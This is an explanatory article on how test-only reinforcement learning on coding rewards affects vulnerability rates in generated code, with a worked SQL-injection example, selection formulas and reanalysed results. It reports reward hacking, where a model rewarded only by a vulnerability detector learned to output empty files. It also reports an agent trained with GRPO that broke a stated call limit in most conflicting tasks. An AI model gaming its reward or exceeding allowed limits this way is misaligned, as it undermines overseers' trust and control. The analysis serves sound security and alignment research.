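# Whether reinforcement learning on verifiable coding rewards changes the vulnerability rate of generated code

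## What do coding rewards check, and how is insecurity measured?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on answers scored by a computer program rather than by a person or a second model. For code, the score usually comes from tests. The model writes a program, the training system runs it on inputs with known correct outputs, and the model receives a reward if the program's outputs match. Models now do very well on tests of this kind. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the leading system scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited benchmark of repairs to real software.

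Code that works can still be insecure. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended, such as disclose other people's records. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue maintained by MITRE, sorts these flaws into numbered types, such as CWE-89 (SQL injection) and CWE-22 (path traversal). Ordinary tests seldom check for any of them, so training on those tests might leave the share of vulnerable programs unchanged. It could also lower that share, if models that write better code also write safer code, or raise it, if code with fewer safeguards passes more easily. The clearest case to study is test-only reinforcement learning (test-only RL), in which passing functional tests is the only thing about the code that earns reward.

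### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In each step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 problems in mathematics, logic and coding, with some randomness so that the answers differ. An answer to a coding problem consists of reasoning followed by a program. A code executor runs the program, normally inside a sandbox (an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine), and compares its behaviour with a preset suite of test cases, but nobody reads the code at any point. Answers earn a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer in the required places. The training system then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, and the next step uses new answers from the adjusted model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained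 with these rule-based rewards alone, went through 10,400 such steps.

The update usually follows one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), keeps each update small: once the probability of an output has moved by more than a set fraction, the training objective offers no further gain for moving it. PPO also needs a value model, a second network of about the same size as the first, which predicts how much reward to expect. An answer then gets credit only for beating the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the limit on each update and dispenses with the value model. In its place GRPO uses the average score of the other attempts at the same problem, along with the attempt itself. If a group of G answers earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i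 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the answer up and a negative one pushes it down. A further term in the objective penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

If 4 of 16 programs pass and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing program about −0.58. All four passing programs get the same advantage, regardless of how carefully they are written. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero, and the tests provide no training signal on that problem.

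Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, which produces a base model. They then usually train it on examples of requests and good responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Reinforcement learning comes after these stages. A reasoning model is one that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers.

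DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes four stages for DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards only, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that added learned judgements of helpfulness and safety. A comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with its base model therefore mixes the effects of all four stages. Isolating the effect of test-only reinforcement learning requires two models that share a starting point and differ, as far as outsiders can tell, in one training stage, but such matched pairs are scarce.

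### Where the tests come from

Much of the reward comes from contest problems. DeepSeek's training data for reinforcement learning included 17,000 of them, in the style of the programming sites Codeforces and LeetCode. The model must write a complete program or function, and hidden tests check whether it gives the right answer quickly enough. Such tests are often not public, so for 7,655 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. The company checked the resulting tests against submissions it knew to be correct and kept those that exposed wrong submissions. Its prompt to the earlier model asked for "adversarial" inputs, but this meant very long strings that make slow algorithms run out of time, not attempts to exploit security flaws.

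A typical contest program reads and prints numbers, without opening a database or serving a web page, so it offers little to attack. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of functional benchmarks in general, arguing that most of their tasks involve no security-critical operation, which makes vulnerable code almost impossible to elicit.

Function-level tasks give the model more opportunities to write insecure code. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and the tests call the function and check what it returns. The function may well have to open a file or query a database, which can be done safely or unsafely. Rewards for these tasks can give partial credit. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the functional part of the reward to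 the fraction of unit tests that the program passes, or to −1 if the program does not run.

Repository tasks come closest to what professional programmers do. The model works as an agent that receives a whole codebase and a bug report, reads and edits files, runs commands, and stops when it considers the bug fixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which each attempt runs in its own container with the full repository and its test suite. An attempt usually takes 15 to 50 actions and earns a reward only if the final patch passes the regression tests for that issue. GRPO then compares 8 to 16 attempts at the same issue. Ready-made collections of executable repositories, such as SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, have made this practical, according to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026). DeepSeek-R1's data also included 8,000 bug fixes from GitHub. The tests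 in a repository task may be the project's own. If the tests that decide the reward include one that the maintainers wrote against an attack, the reward unintentionally covers a little security.

### A function that passes its tests and leaks the table

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to most databases. Consider a Python function that looks up a user by name:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
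    query = f"SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function pastes the name into the text of the query. It passes if a tester creates a table with two users, Alice and Bob, and checks that searching for Alice returns her row. It also passes if the tester searches for Carol and expects an empty list.

Now let the name come from a search box on a website, and let a visitor type `' OR '1'='1` into it. The first quotation mark closes the string that the programmer opened, and the database takes the rest as part of the command:

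```sql
SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The condition after OR is true of every row, so the visitor receives the e-mail address of every user. This is SQL injection. The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Here the program sends the query and the name to the database separately. The database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, finds no match, and returns an empty list. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite "Use parameterized queries" among the rules from established catalogues of secure coding practice.

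Both versions pass the tests for Alice and Carol, so they earn the same reward, and under GRPO two such programs in the same group have identical advantages. But the name O'Brien breaks the formatted version because its apostrophe ends the string early, causing a database syntax error. The formatted version would fail a functional test that used this name and the other version would pass, even if the test wasn't written to check security. So a reward based on functional tests can penalize a vulnerability, but only when the test inputs happen to trigger it.

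### Three ways of finding vulnerabilities

Researchers have used static analysers, security tests and working exploits to measure how often a model writes the formatted version rather than the parameterised one across thousands of programs.

A static analyser checks code for vulnerabilities without running it. The simplest rules match text, such as calls to `strcpy`, a C function that copies a string without checking that it fits. More elaborate analysers trace data flow. Yao and colleagues' detector marks user input as a source and the database call as a sink, and it reports a vulnerability if any path connects them without a safeguard such as a parameterised query. The formatted `find_user` contains such a path, which is one line long.

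CyberSecEval is the best-known benchmark that uses static analysis. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, wrote 189 rules covering 50 CWE types in eight programming languages. They searched open-source code for lines that break a rule and made each one a test case. In the autocomplete version, the model continues the code from the ten lines before the insecure one. In the instruction version, a language model turns the surrounding code into a request, and the model under test writes code to fulfil it. The benchmark then checks the outputs against the same rules and reports the share that break none.

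The design takes little effort to run and has broad coverage, but it doesn't test whether the code works. Bhatt and colleagues knew that useless code could score well on security, so they also measured quality by how closely the output resembles the original code. But the original code was included in the benchmark because it is insecure, so a model that reproduces the risky line word for word gains on quality and loses on security. Any conflict between the two scores is therefore partly an artefact of the design. Static rules also miss some flaws and flag some safe code.

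Security tests run the program on a hostile input and observe what happens, so nobody has to read the code. CWEval, a benchmark built by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task comes with functional tests and security tests for the same program. For a denial-of-service weakness, the security tests check whether the program finishes within a time limit. For a memory error in C, they use the report of a tool that monitors memory access, and for SQL injection, they check the state of the data afterwards. A test of `find_user` could pass in the visitor's string and fail any version that returns rows, regardless of how the programmer wrote the query.

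CWEval's task descriptions never mention security, so the model has to notice the danger on its own, as it would with a user who knows nothing about injection. Every task has two reference solutions that pass the functional tests, but only one of them passes the security tests. Together they show that working code for the task can contain the flaw and that a programmer can avoid it without breaking anything. The tasks are deliberately easy to program, so that ordinary coding errors don't obscure security failures.

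*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole applications. A model writes the backend of a web service, the part that runs on the server and handles logins, uploads and data. The 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks in six languages. Each application runs in a container, where functional tests send it ordinary requests and then exploits written by security experts attack it, covering 13 CWE types. A successful exploit is very strong evidence that the application is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that a particular attack did not work, and a cleverer attacker might still get through. The share of programs that survive is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure, as it is in CWEval's security tests.

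### Four rates

Once each program has been judged for functionality and security, researchers can calculate a percentage from the results in several ways, and the choice of method can reverse the conclusion.

- The functional rate is the share of generated programs that pass the functional tests.
- The secure rate is the share of all generated programs in which no vulnerability is found, whether or not they work. The vulnerability rate is its complement.
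- The joint rate is the share of all generated programs that both work and are secure.
- The conditional secure rate is the share of working programs that are secure, which equals the joint rate divided by the functional rate.

The literature has its own names for these. Peng and colleagues write func@1 for the functional rate and func-sec@1 for the joint rate, while BaxBench has pass@1 and sec_pass@1. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, report the complement of the conditional secure rate as the "conditional vulnerability rate". The number after the @ sign is how many attempts the model gets. If b of the n programs sampled for a task are both working and secure, the chance that k random picks include at least one of them is

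$$1 - \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and func-sec@k is the average of this chance over all tasks. For a single attempt it reduces to b/n.

An invented example shows how far the rates can diverge. A model writes 100 programs before a round of test-only RL and 100 programs for the same tasks afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 20 | 40 |
| Working but vulnerable | 20 | 40 |
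| Broken, no vulnerability found | 50 | 15 |
| Broken and vulnerable | 10 | 5 |
| **Functional rate** | 40% | 80% |
| **Secure rate** | 70% | 55% |
| **Joint rate** | 20% | 40% |
| **Conditional secure rate** | 50% | 50% |

The secure rate has fallen by 15 points, the joint rate has doubled, and the conditional secure rate has not changed, because many broken programs became working ones. A program that crashes before it reaches the database cannot leak the database, so such programs inflated the secure rate while they were common. Reported alone, the secure rate could suggest that training made the model less secure, and the joint rate could suggest the opposite.

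This problem has occurred in practice. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for a clean report from their detector, it learned to output empty files and comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. Peng and colleagues found a milder case in CodeLlama-7B, a small open model. Fine-tuning it for security raised the conditional secure rate from about 45% to 48% but lowered the joint rate from 13.8% to 7.4%.

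The rate that matters depends on how the code will be used. A developer who uses the model's first answer without testing it should look at the joint rate, the chance that the answer works and is secure. A developer who runs the tests, discards whatever fails and ships the rest needs the conditional secure rate. The second case is probably more common, since people notice broken code but tend to miss an injection flaw in code that works. A security team preparing for the flaws that will reach it may care most about the share of all generated programs that work but are vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues track this share as the functional rate minus the joint rate, and in the invented example it doubles from 20% to 40%. The secure rate alone mainly predicts how often a scanner will flag nothing in unfiltered output. CyberSecEval reports it because the other rates require functional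 tests, which it lacks.

The conditional secure rate is the natural measure of how training affects a model's habits, but it can also mislead, because the set of working programs changes as the model improves. Suppose that training lets a model finish file-upload services that it previously could not, and that safe file uploads are hard to write. The new programs join the denominator, many of them are vulnerable, and the conditional secure rate drops even if the model handles every older task exactly as before. Comparing only tasks that the model could solve both before and after training removes most of this distortion.

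## What should a reward that ignores security do to security?

Test-only RL can change how secure a model's code is even though the reward doesn't measure security. A difference in how often secure and insecure programs pass the tests is enough. The effect is easy to calculate in an idealised version of training, which treats a language model as a list of programs it might write for one task, each with its own probability, and assumes that training can raise or lower each probability separately. Real training is more complicated, and some of the complications affect the result.

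### The selection formula

Suppose that each program's probability grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. If p(y) is the probability of program y, R(y) its reward and R̄ the average reward, then

$$\frac{dp(y)}{dt} = p(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar R\bigr)$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how fitter types spread through a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the equation with the natural policy gradient, a standard way of updating a model in reinforcement learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a kind of natural selection among answers.

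With a test-only reward, R is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails, so R̄ is the functional rate. Let S be the secure rate, a the pass rate of secure programs and b the pass rate of insecure ones. Adding up the equation over all secure programs gives dS/dt = S(a − R̄). Since R̄ = Sa + (1 − S)b, this becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S(1-S)(a-b)$$

The secure rate rises if secure programs pass more often than insecure ones and falls if they pass less often. The factor S(1 − S) is largest when half the programs are secure and is zero when they are all of one type, because the reward then can't favor one type over the other.

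Two programs that both pass get the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and their relative odds don't change. The conditional secure rate should therefore stay the same. Take the invented model from the previous section, which starts with a secure rate of 70% and a conditional secure rate of 50%. Only 20 of its 70 secure programs work, against 20 of its 30 vulnerable ones, so a is about 29%, b is about 67%, and the secure rate must fall. It falls towards 50% as the failing programs disappear, while the joint rate rises in proportion to the functional rate. In this idealisation, test-only RL moves the secure rate to the model's initial conditional secure rate without changing how often its working code is secure.

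Rad and colleagues tested the sign of the formula on correctness and did not measure security. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems with GRPO and deliberately corrupted the rewards. In their theory, the outcome depends on the chance that a correct program earns the reward minus the chance that an incorrect one does. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when this difference was positive and fell when it was negative. If "secure" replaces "correct", the difference becomes a − b. Rad and colleagues also derive that GRPO's normalisation changes the speed of selection but not its direction.

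### A group of eight

The same logic applies to a single GRPO update. Suppose the model writes eight programs for one task and six pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failing one about −1.73.

If four of the eight programs are secure, four are insecure, and one of each fails, the advantages in each set sum to 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, which is zero up to rounding, so the update favours neither set. If both failures are secure programs, the advantages sum to 2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, or about −2.3, for the secure set and +2.3 for the insecure set. The update then favours the insecure programs, even though the tests don't measure security.

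Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare failures extra weight. Suppose seven programs pass and the only failure is secure. The push against security is then about 1.5, compared with 0.5 without the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, since GRPO gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. So a safeguard that only occasionally causes a failure can still matter late in training, when most groups contain few failures, though the pressure ends once every attempt passes.

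### What safeguards do to the pass rate

Everything so far depends on a − b, and its sign depends on the safeguard and on the tests. Many safeguards make no difference to the tests. The parameterised query passes the tests for Alice and Carol exactly as the formatted one does. Or take a function that creates the secret token in a password-reset link:

```python
def reset_token():
    return secrets.token_hex(16)
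```

A typical test checks that the token has 32 hexadecimal characters and that two calls return different tokens. A version built on Python's ordinary `random` module also passes, but an attacker who sees enough of its output can predict later tokens. Here a equals b, so the idealisation predicts no change.

Safeguards can also cost passes. This function reads a file that a user has uploaded, and it blocks path traversal, in which an attacker asks for a name such as `../../etc/passwd`, by accepting only simple names:

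```python
def read_upload(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9_.]+", name):
        raise ValueError("invalid file name")
    return open(os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)).read()
```

A test that reads `q3 report.txt` fails because the filename check rejects the space, and it passes if the check is removed. If two of the four secure programs in a group of eight validate names this strictly, and the other six programs pass, the result is the push of 2.3 against security. A more careful check works out the full path and confirms that it lies inside the upload folder, and a program that uses it passes. The tests therefore penalise overly strict safeguards rather than safeguards in general. Whether training ends at the careful check or at no check depends on which the model already writes.

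Extra code also creates more opportunities for ordinary bugs, and GRPO itself has a bias against length. Liu and colleagues point out that it averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so short correct answers get larger updates per token than long ones. A 200-token program would get 25% more weight per token than a 250-token version with a safeguard. But reasoning tokens count towards the length too, and after 5,000 of them the difference shrinks to 1%. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that the bias matters little in GRPO, where updates from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, and matters more in GSPO, a variant that scores whole sequences. The effect is probably minor for reasoning models.

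When a safeguard reliably lowers reward, training can push an agent strongly towards violating it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tests this with tasks in which breaking a stated rule always increases reward. In one task, the agent is allowed a limited number of calls to an outside service, but calls beyond the limit still work and produce more genuine output. After Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on the task reward alone, the agent did more real work but also broke the limit more often. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, the rate of reward-increasing violations on a task of this type reached 97.9% after 128 updates. A fixed penalty for each violation partly reversed this effect. The conflict is much sharper than in ordinary coding, where most safeguards don't lower the score on most tests, but the experiment shows that the same reward can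 make an agent more capable and more likely to break rules.

Other safeguards earn passes. Consider a C function that returns one reading from an array:

```c
int get_reading(const int *values, int count, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= count) return -1;
    return values[i];
}
```

Without the check, a request past the end of the array returns whatever lies next in memory, which is an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) and can expose secrets. A test that expects −1 for a missing reading will fail that version, even if the tester never considered security. Error handling often works the same way, since a program that crashes on empty or malformed input fails the test and also interrupts the service it was running. In these cases a exceeds b and the secure rate rises. Test-only RL should reduce memory errors and crashes more than weak tokens or SQL injection, because ordinary inputs are much more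 likely to expose them. A single vulnerability rate averages over all of these, so it can stay flat while some vulnerabilities become more common and others less. How often real training tests favor the secure version has to be measured, and contest problems and weak test suites may well differ from repository tests.

### Where the idealisation breaks

A real model generates all programs from the same parameters, so training that makes one program more likely can also change the probability of others, which the idealisation ignores. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, estimate how far an update on one answer changes the probability of another by comparing the parameter changes that would make each more likely. On mathematics problems, answers reinforced each other much more when they used the same solution method than when they used different ones. Training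 therefore acts on methods, or habits, at least as much as on single answers.

The prediction that working code will stay as secure as before is weaker if training changes a model's habits rather than selecting single programs. Suppose half of a model's programs validate their input strictly and are secure, and 75% of these pass the tests. The other half skip validation, are vulnerable, and all pass. The conditional secure rate, which is the share of passing programs that are secure, is 43%. If training could select single programs, it would keep the validated ones that pass, and the rate would stay at 43%. If it can only make validation more or less common, the validated programs that pass decline along with those that fail. Once only 20% of programs validate their input, the conditional secure rate is 16%. Training can also raise the rate if a safeguard makes programs more likely to pass.

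Reinforcement learning on one kind of prompt can also change behaviour on another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Apart from the labels, the questions were identical. Reinforcement learning on the A questions made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and on B it fell from 40% to zero, although no B question had appeared in that stage of training. The same thing happened without labels, when the two sets were different kinds of exam question. The researchers linked the behaviours by hand, so the result shows that the effect can occur but not how large it usually is. For code, it means that a − b on the training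 problems may not determine what happens on other tasks. If terse code without input checks earns more reward on contest problems, the model may write the same way for a web service.

Whether equally rewarded programs keep the same odds relative to each other depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues show that they do under the natural gradient, which produces the replicator equation. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the more common of two equally rewarded programs becomes even more likely relative to the other, because each success raises a program's underlying score and the more common program accumulates more successes. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for GRPO. They find that among approaches that pass, the one that is most common at the start eventually takes over, though this effect weakens as failures become rare.

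Under Rad and colleagues' equation, the most common single approach among passing programs grows, even if it accounts for less than half of them. Suppose 40% of passing programs use a parameterised query and 60% paste the name into the query with one kind of formatting. The vulnerable approach then grows. If the 60% is instead split evenly between two unrelated styles of pasting, the parameterised query is the most common approach at 40%, so it grows. The same conditional secure rate can therefore rise or fall, depending on how the vulnerable programs are divided among approaches.

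Experiments confirm this concentration but suggest that which option wins is less predictable. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of solution formats for mathematics, some of them written as code, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models usually settled on one format within the first pass over the training questions. In one run, the winning format began with 28% of the answers and its rival with 62%. When pretraining included twice as much of the rival's format, the starting shares were similar, but the rival won despite being less accurate, and overall accuracy dropped. Details that didn't affect the reward also became fixed, such as which quotation marks the model put around the description at the top of a function. The choice between two ways of writing code to generate a token could become fixed in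 the same way.

Chance can also change how secure a model's code is. In the earlier group of eight programs, four were secure. If the secure and insecure programs have the same true pass rate and two programs fail, both failures land among the secure ones 21% of the time, which gives the push of 2.3 against security by luck alone. Both land among the insecure ones equally often, so the average push is zero, but a single training run may not stay near that average. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift and find that the fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the group size. If the model stops producing an approach altogether, that approach cannot earn the reward that would bring it back. A small change in security between a model and its trained successor could therefore be drift, and the way to find out is to repeat the training from the same starting model.

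### A penalty for drifting, and the guardrails result

GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting one, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This averages, over the answers that the trained model gives, the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become than under the reference model. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Training then maximises

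$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, most of them at Amazon Web Services, argue from this objective that verifiable rewards leave a model's safety guardrails intact. They sort possible answers into paths, each with a fixed chance g of success and a fixed chance s of being safe. The best model under the objective multiplies the reference probability of each path by w = exp(g/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. The average safety then changes by

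$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

where π* is that best model. The main text gives this only as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof in the appendix establishes equality, which is more useful because it also gives the direction. If safe paths succeed less often, safety falls.

Applied to code, the result agrees with the selection formula. If every program either passes or fails and β is very small, the right-hand side becomes the covariance between being secure and passing, divided by the functional rate. That covariance is S(1 − S)(a − b). In the invented example it equals −0.08, and dividing by 0.40 gives −0.20, the same fall from 70% to 50%. The penalty slows the movement or stops it partway, but doesn't favour security as such.

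Cho and colleagues obtain zero change by assuming that safety and success are statistically independent, which is the point in dispute for secure code. They also give a worst-case bound for when that assumption fails, equal to the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between the two models. For pass-or-fail programs and a tiny β, the bound is √(1/F − 1), where F is the reference model's functional rate. At F = 90%, it allows a change of 33 percentage points. At F = 50%, it allows 100 points, so any change is possible.

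Training used a β of only 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. At 0.001, a path whose chance of success is one percentage point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight at the optimum. At 0.0001, the factor has 44 digits. The theorem describes that optimum, but training stopped early, and the short run may explain mild changes better than the penalty does.

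Zhao and colleagues found that making the penalty coefficient ten times larger preserved some answers in a second format with little loss of accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that when GRPO with such a penalty converges, the final pass rate depends on the reference model's pass rate. Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty prevents the model from concentrating on the best strategy once the reward gap between it and the next best is large enough relative to β. The theorem matters less for safeguards that don't affect test results, because the reward gap is then zero and the penalty keeps the odds of including the safeguard at their starting value.

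Many developers leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues explain that it is usually meant to keep a model within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based reward does not need this protection. That is reasonable for correctness. But tests are a poor guide to security however much or little the model has changed, so dropping the penalty removes one of the few things that would preserve habits the tests don't check.

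The guardrails claim is based on experiments in which Cho and colleagues compared models' responses to harmful requests, such as demands for hate speech or dangerous physical advice, before and after training. A classifier judged the answers. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards, but rose by 25 points in models fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. For CodeR1, the one model trained on coding rewards, the rate went from 14.3% to 14.9% on the largest set of 1,000 prompts, a negligible change. On the same prompts, the rate for the 32-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond sampling error. Much of the average decrease came from a mathematics model whose rate started at 63% and fell to 53% or 38%, depending on the algorithm.

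Refusals might survive this training because the training problems contain no harmful requests. Refusing is therefore never rewarded or penalized, and training can change it only through spillover in shared parameters. Secure coding is more exposed, because the program that is rewarded for passing is the same program that contains or lacks the vulnerability. If programs with safeguards pass more or less often than programs without them, the reward directly changes how often the model includes safeguards. A model can refuse every request to write malware and still insert user input directly into an SQL query when asked for a search box.

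## What happened when models were trained on tests alone?

The selection formula requires only the pass rates of secure and insecure programs, and a published experiment provides both. Yao and colleagues built REAL, a training framework that rewards a model for passing functional tests and a vulnerability detector's checks. To see what each reward contributes, they ran an ablation, removing one component and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. One arm kept only the functional tests, which makes it test-only RL, and it forms a matched pair with the model it started from.

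### How the experiment worked

Yao and colleagues started with Alibaba's open code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These models are instruction-tuned and answer without long reasoning. The team trained them using PPO, with a small bonus for varied output and a penalty (coefficient 0.001) for drifting from the starting model. The test reward gave partial credit and penalised crashes.

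The tasks came from three sets, each with separate training and test tasks.

- SecCodePLT+ has 655 training and 164 test tasks. It adds a detector for 17 CWE types, including command injection, cross-site scripting and missing authorisation, to an older benchmark called SecCodePLT.
- SafeSQL has 339 training and 85 test tasks, all of which involve querying a database. The researchers wrote seed programs and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce variations on them. SQL injection is the only weakness it measures.
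- APPS+ has 2,038 training and 519 test tasks, all algorithmic problems. Its quality check is a type checker, so it says nothing about security, but it makes a useful comparison.

The researchers built their own detector after finding that CodeQL, GitHub's widely used static analyser, worked poorly on SecCodePLT+. They designed it to miss as few flaws as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. Models that they fine-tuned on safe reference solutions still failed the detector on about half of the SecCodePLT+ test tasks, which suggests that some of its alarms are false. Comparisons of failure rates before and after training are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates, provided that training doesn't change how often safe code triggers an alarm.

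### What changed

The table gives each rate in percent, before and after test-only training. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| Test set and model | Functional | Secure | Joint | Conditional secure | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 12.8 → 73.2 | 36.0 → 14.0 | 3.7 → 8.5 | 28.6 → 11.7 | 9.1 → 64.6 |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 28.0 → 76.8 | 33.5 → 28.0 | 11.0 → 20.7 | 39.1 → 27.0 | 17.1 → 56.1 |
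| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 29.9 → 78.0 | 39.0 → 34.8 | 11.0 → 28.7 | 36.7 → 36.7 | 18.9 → 49.4 |
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 41.2 → 77.6 | 54.1 → 4.7 | 20.0 → 2.4 | 48.6 → 3.0 | 21.2 → 75.3 |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 60.0 → 85.9 | 45.9 → 8.2 | 27.1 → 5.9 | 45.1 → 6.8 | 32.9 → 80.0 |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 64.7 → 87.1 | 88.2 → 5.9 | 58.8 → 3.5 | 90.9 → 4.1 | 5.9 → 83.5 |

In all six comparisons, the functional rate rose, the secure rate fell, and the share of programs that work but are vulnerable rose.

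The 7B model on SecCodePLT+ behaved much as the idealised theory predicts. Its secure rate fell by about four points, its joint rate more than doubled, and its conditional secure rate stayed at 36.7%. Someone who discarded the code that failed its tests would therefore have seen no change in how often the remaining code was insecure. Every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests one program per task, and the two conditional rates are 18 out of 49 and 47 out of 128. The exact match is partly luck, because with counts this small the true change could plausibly be as large as 16 points in either direction.

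For the 0.5B model, the conditional secure rate fell from 6 of 21 working programs (29%) to 14 of 120 (12%). The starting rate is imprecise because the sample is so small, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 50%. Training added 99 working programs, but only 8 that were also secure. If the model treated the 21 tasks it could already solve exactly as before, then only about 8% of the newly solved tasks had secure solutions, and the rate fell because the model began to solve tasks on which it writes insecure code. The totals would look the same if training had instead made the model write less secure code on the same tasks. Only results for individual tasks could distinguish these explanations.

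On SafeSQL, training removed secure solutions to problems the largest model (7B) could already solve. The model wrote a working and secure program for 50 of the 85 tasks before training and for 3 after, so at least 47 tasks lost theirs. Only 11 tasks had a failing program after training, so on at least 36 tasks a working but vulnerable program must have replaced a working, secure one. The increase in vulnerable programs therefore did not come only from newly solved problems.

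The results show no clear trend with model size to extrapolate. On SecCodePLT+, the conditional secure rate fell most for the smallest model and not at all for the largest. On SafeSQL, the largest model's rate fell most because it started highest and all three models ended between 3% and 7%.

### Testing the selection formula

According to the formula, the secure rate rises when secure programs pass more often than insecure ones. It can also predict how far the rate should move. Selection among single programs leaves the mix within the passing group unchanged, and likewise the mix within the failing group. If c is the initial conditional secure rate, d is the initial share of failing programs that are secure, and F′ is the functional rate after training, the new secure rate should be

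$$S' = F'c + (1-F')d$$

For the 7B model on SafeSQL, c is 50/55, d is 25/30 and F′ is 74/85, so the predicted secure rate is 90%. The next table shows the same calculation for every comparison. For APPS+, "secure" means that the type checker found nothing wrong.

| Test set and model | Secure programs that passed before training | Insecure programs that passed before training | Secure rate before | Predicted after | Observed after |
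|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 10% | 14% | 36% | 31% | 14% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 33% | 26% | 34% | 37% | 28% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 28% | 31% | 39% | 37% | 35% |
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 37% | 46% | 54% | 51% | 5% |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 59% | 61% | 46% | 45% | 8% |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 67% | 50% | 88% | 90% | 6% |
| APPS+, 0.5B | 23% | 19% | 22% | 22% | 17% |
| APPS+, 3B | 70% | 47% | 14% | 15% | 15% |
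| APPS+, 7B | 68% | 57% | 16% | 16% | 15% |

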